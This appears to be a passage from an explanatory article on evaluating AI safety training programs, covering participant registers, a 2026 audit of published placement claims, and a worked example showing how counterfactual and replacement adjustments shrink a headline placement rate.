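Even counting each person once requires programs to compare their participant lists. A shared register would need a stable identifier for each person, since names and email addresses change. It would also need each person's start and end dates for every program, including reading groups, and should record whether they worked in AI safety before each one. To compare costs, it would need the amount each program spent per participant.

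That would be enough to find the overlaps, but calculating Shapley values also requires an estimate of how likely people are to enter the field after each combination of programs. Here are invented figures for a bootcamp and a fellowship.

| Attended | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Bootcamp only | 20% |
| Fellowship only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

The bootcamp adds 10 percentage points if it comes first in the calculation (20 − 10) and 30 if it comes second (70 − 40), so its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The fellowship adds 30 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 40. The two values add up to 60 points, the difference between attending both programs and attending neither. The programs' counterfactual credits are 30 and 50, which add up to 80.

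Researchers could not safely take these four percentages from a register of alumni. People who attend both programs are probably more committed than people who stop after one, so some of the difference between 20 and 70 percent would be a selection effect. The register would also need to include rejected applications, with scores, so that researchers could compare bootcamp alumni who narrowly got into the fellowship with those who narrowly missed it. Three programs have eight possible combinations of attendance and ten have 1,024, so most combinations would contain too few people to study.

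Kairos hopes Talent Commons, its database of participants and job applicants, will also become a way to track the impact of training programs. People will be able to see everything on their own profiles, add to it and opt out at any time. Their additions could help fill in the missing reading groups, if the form asks about reading groups by name.

A shared survey may get people to answer more easily than each program could alone. Open Philanthropy got replies from 217 of the 242 people it invited, about 90 percent, to a survey that took two to three hours. It paid them $200 each, and many were already close to the organization or its advisers, so a bootcamp's alumni might be less willing to answer. Open Philanthropy also let 80,000 Hours and another organization use the same questionnaire to study their own impact, so they didn't have to write separate ones.

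Kairos is piloting Talent Commons with organizations in the United States and expects to add many more. Until programs elsewhere join, someone who went from an ML4Good camp in France to SPAR could appear in it only as a SPAR alumnus.

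## Reporting a placement figure and checking someone else's

Organizers can adjust a placement figure for missing replies, selection and replacement, but few publish the numbers an outsider would need to do the same. The best guide to what they do publish is a 2026 audit by Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. Thomas-Walters used AI tools to search the public material of 17 programs, then checked every figure against the live web page.

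Most of the 17 are in the Bay Area, London, Cambridge or Washington. Talos works in Brussels, while AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Apart Research work mostly online. None is in Asia, and the list leaves out ML4Good, WhiteBox and AIS Collab Germany. It also lists both Kairos and SPAR, which Kairos runs, so one organization's practices can count more than once.

| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
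|---|---|
| A comparison with people who didn't attend | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the highest placement figures appeared in the least rigorous documents. LASR Labs, a London research fellowship for 12 to 16 people at a time, wrote that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos gave its 70 percent figure only in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report. MATS and the London bootcamp ARENA had published impact reports, and their figures were lower and came with limitations.

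Several organizations each gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, such as a blog and a job advertisement. Thomas-Walters didn't suspect dishonesty, since old numbers easily stay online after an organization updates its evidence. Putting a date beside each figure would clear up much of the confusion.

According to the audit, better-funded programs seem to evaluate their results less rigorously. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot has raised $35 million and advertised that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or explaining how it got the number. Kairos raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people.

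This pattern has at least one large exception. MATS has more money than any of the others, according to Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, and Thomas-Walters called it one of the most transparent programs in the audit. BlueDot Impact has also done much better in the past. For its 2022 course, it traced everyone and separated out those who were already in the field, which gave a figure that others could check. It later advertised a figure that couldn't be checked.

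### Replies to the audit

Kidd had a different explanation for the link between money and disclosure. Kidd thought AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had less reason to pay for one. If that's right, the lack of an outside assessment is only weak evidence that a program performs badly, and funders could get more programs to disclose results by asking for them before renewing a grant.

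Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had done several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. These evaluations may be good, but they don't help a small donor, an applicant, or an organizer in Warsaw who wants to copy what works. One reader also objected that a grantmaker looks for the best use of its money among its options, which is a different task from measuring what a program caused. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, relies on specialists' studies to learn whether a treatment works before deciding whether to fund it.

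Kidd would prefer a capable independent team to an internal review, but thought such a team would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers already struggle to hire. This hiring problem is an obstacle to judging whether someone's research makes AI safer, but much less of one to counting how many people started a bootcamp and how many of them now have jobs.

Another commenter thought programs at this stage should choose a short-term performance measure and have a talented manager work on improving it, rather than worry about proving that they work. This might produce better teaching, but the placement rate would be a risky choice of measure, because the easiest way to raise it is to admit people who are already on their way into the field.

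ML4Good published its impact assessment in response to the audit. MATS may also report more soon, as Kidd said it was working on an updated impact analysis. Some details in the audit may already be out of date. For example, it lists a MATS cohort as 60 people, while MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026.

### From 70 percent to about four people

A hypothetical fellowship in Central Europe has had 60 participants, at a total cost of $120,000. Eighteen months after admitting them, its two organizers send out a survey. Thirty people answer, and 21 of them work in AI safety. The organizers could truthfully report that 70 percent of respondents work in the field, but a reader who applied that rate to all 60 alumni would conclude that 42 do.

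The organizers then look up the other 30 and find eight more with safety jobs. The confirmed total is 29 of 60, or 48 percent. If they can't trace five people, the true number could be as high as 34.

According to the application forms, six of the 29 were already working in AI safety when they applied. The organizers take these six out of both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves 23 of 54 people, or 43 percent.

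Next they look up 40 near-miss applicants, leaving out anyone who was already in the field. Ten of the 40, or 25 percent, now have safety jobs. At that rate, 13.5 of the 54 alumni would have entered the field anyway, so the fellowship brought in about 23 − 13.5 = 9.5 people.

Finally, the organizers ask hiring managers whether somebody equally good would otherwise have filled those jobs. The answers suggest that this is true of 60 percent of them, which leaves 9.5 × 0.4 = 3.8, or about four people.

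| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent of all alumni, as a reader might assume | 42 | $2,900 |
| Alumni found in safety jobs | 29 | $4,100 |
| Those who weren't in the field beforehand | 23 | $5,200 |
| Those who wouldn't have entered it anyway | 9.5 | $12,600 |
| Those whom nobody equally good would have replaced | 3.8 | $31,600 |

A funder comparing two programs has to use the same row for both. Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. That corresponds to the $12,600 in this example, because it deducts people who would have joined anyway but doesn't adjust for replacement. Comparing it with another program's $2,900 would make the camp look expensive only because the figures come from different rows. Arb couldn't find a comparable estimate for MATS or similar programs.

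#### How firm each step is

The organizers got from 42 to 23 by counting people. Their definition of a safety job affects the result, but a skeptic could check the same profiles and dispute individual cases.

The 9.5 is much less certain, because 54 alumni and 40 near-misses are small groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between 43 and 25 percent runs from about −1 to 36 percentage points. For 54 people, that range runs from a loss of about one person to a gain of about 20. The interval accounts only for chance, and any remaining selection effect would make the gain smaller than 9.5.

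The comparison is also flawed because the organizers found some alumni's jobs through the survey but relied on tracing alone for the near-misses. If tracing alone would have found 20 of the 23 alumni, a like-for-like comparison would give 20 − 13.5 = 6.5 people. Assuming that tracing misses the same share of jobs in both groups, the corrected gain is 6.5 × 23/20, or about 7.5. The organizers should therefore trace all alumni, including those who answered the survey, and use only the traced results for this step.

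Replacement, the share of jobs that somebody equally good would have filled, is the least certain part of the calculation. This table changes only that share and keeps the 9.5 fixed.

| Replacement rate | People added |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 7.6 |
| 40% | 5.7 |
| 60% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.9 |

The highest result is five times the lowest, although the training is the same in every row. Past hiring may not show which row is right. A reader with a background in education assessment pointed out that university graduates mostly look for kinds of jobs that existed before they enrolled, while many AI safety jobs are created while fellows are still in training. An organizer without evidence from employers should publish the 9.5 and the whole table rather than a single row.

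The calculation also leaves out any time the fellowship saved the 13.5 people who would have entered the field anyway. A program that mainly aims to help people enter the field sooner should report the time saved separately, in years of work.

#### Why not divide the credit as well?

Many of the 23 alumni might have attended other programs too. If some near-misses attended another fellowship that alumni also attended, the organizers' figure of 9.5 already includes a deduction for it. In that case, giving that fellowship half the credit for half of the alumni, which would lower the figure to about 7.1, would deduct for it twice.

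The 25 percent baseline includes near-misses who entered the field with help from other training. Suppose that five of the 13.5 alumni who would have entered anyway would have done so through the other fellowship. The organizers have already subtracted those five from their total. Taking off a further share for the same fellowship would subtract its contribution twice.

The 9.5 is therefore already an estimate of what this program adds while the others continue. It isn't a share of a common total, so a funder can't add it to another program's estimate.

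### What a team of two can report

A program run by two people can't do everything an evaluation specialist would like. It can leave out regression discontinuity and Shapley values, and with only 13 alumni it shouldn't try to estimate its baseline entry rate alone. It can still publish a page that states:

- how many people applied, started and finished, with the placement figure as a share of everyone who started;
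- what the organizers counted as a safety job and on what date, with further training and placements the program pays for on separate lines;
- how many people answered the survey, how many the organizers traced, and how many they couldn't find;
- how many already worked in AI safety when they applied;
- where alumni lived when they applied and where they live now, if the program claims to build up its region;
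- what the program cost in total, including salaries;
- how many alumni would probably have entered the field anyway and where that estimate comes from, or a plain admission that nobody knows;
- who did the counting, and whether they work for the program.

Most of this information is already in the application forms and the accounts. Looking up 60 alumni and 40 near-misses at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for each organizer. Choosing the definition of a safety job before the cohort starts and posting it publicly with a date takes less than an hour, but none of the 17 programs in the audit had done it.

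Tracing should be enough for the near-misses, but a survey could tell the organizers what other training these applicants found. Impact Academy surveyed its 30 strongest rejected applicants and got only 14 replies. One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer. Offering this to 40 people would cost at most $2,000, less than 2 percent of the invented fellowship's budget.

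That fellowship could put its main results into one paragraph:

> Sixty people started our fellowship. Eighteen months after we admitted them, 29 had full-time jobs in AI safety, including six who were already in the field when they applied. We couldn't find five of the 60. Ten of 40 applicants we narrowly rejected now have such jobs. We estimate that about ten people entered the field because of us, but the true number could be from zero to 20. We don't know how many of their jobs someone else would have done equally well. The program cost $120,000.

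A funder can use this to compare programs, and another researcher can replace any number they doubt and redo the calculation, though few donors will find it as exciting as "70 percent of our alumni work in AI safety".

### Checking a published figure

The quickest check is to find how many people a percentage is based on. If a program gives only the percentage, a reader can't calculate bounds or tell how much one more job offer would have changed the result. The wording also affects who is counted. "Graduates" may leave out everyone who dropped out, and "have gone on to work in AI safety" may include people who have since left. "Impactful roles" could mean almost anything unless the program defines the term.

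It also helps to look for alumni who did something the organizers didn't want. MATS named five who had gone to work on AI capabilities, including one on a team at Anthropic that trains new models. It later cut the list to three because two hadn't finished the program within the period the report covered, and it explained that two of the remaining three had answered the survey too late to appear in the statistics. Correcting the list openly is a good sign. If a program with 80 alumni reports no one who left the field or took a job the organizers regret, it has probably lost track of some people.

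Careful caveats don't guarantee that the numbers are right. *Where do MATS alumni go?* says its results are best read as an upper bound on the program's impact, but its table puts 94 percent of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Both can be true only if nearly all of them have two employers, or if the analysis counted the same employer under both headings. The text also says that professional connections and a stronger resume dominate the list of benefits, although more respondents chose research or technical skill than either of those. A reader can catch such mistakes without the underlying data by checking whether the reported numbers and claims can all be true at once.

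If doubts remain, a funder can ask for the spreadsheet behind the figure, with the names removed. It should have one row for each person who started the program, showing what they were doing when they applied, what they are doing now, and how the organizers found out. Organizers who counted their alumni carefully will already have most of it.
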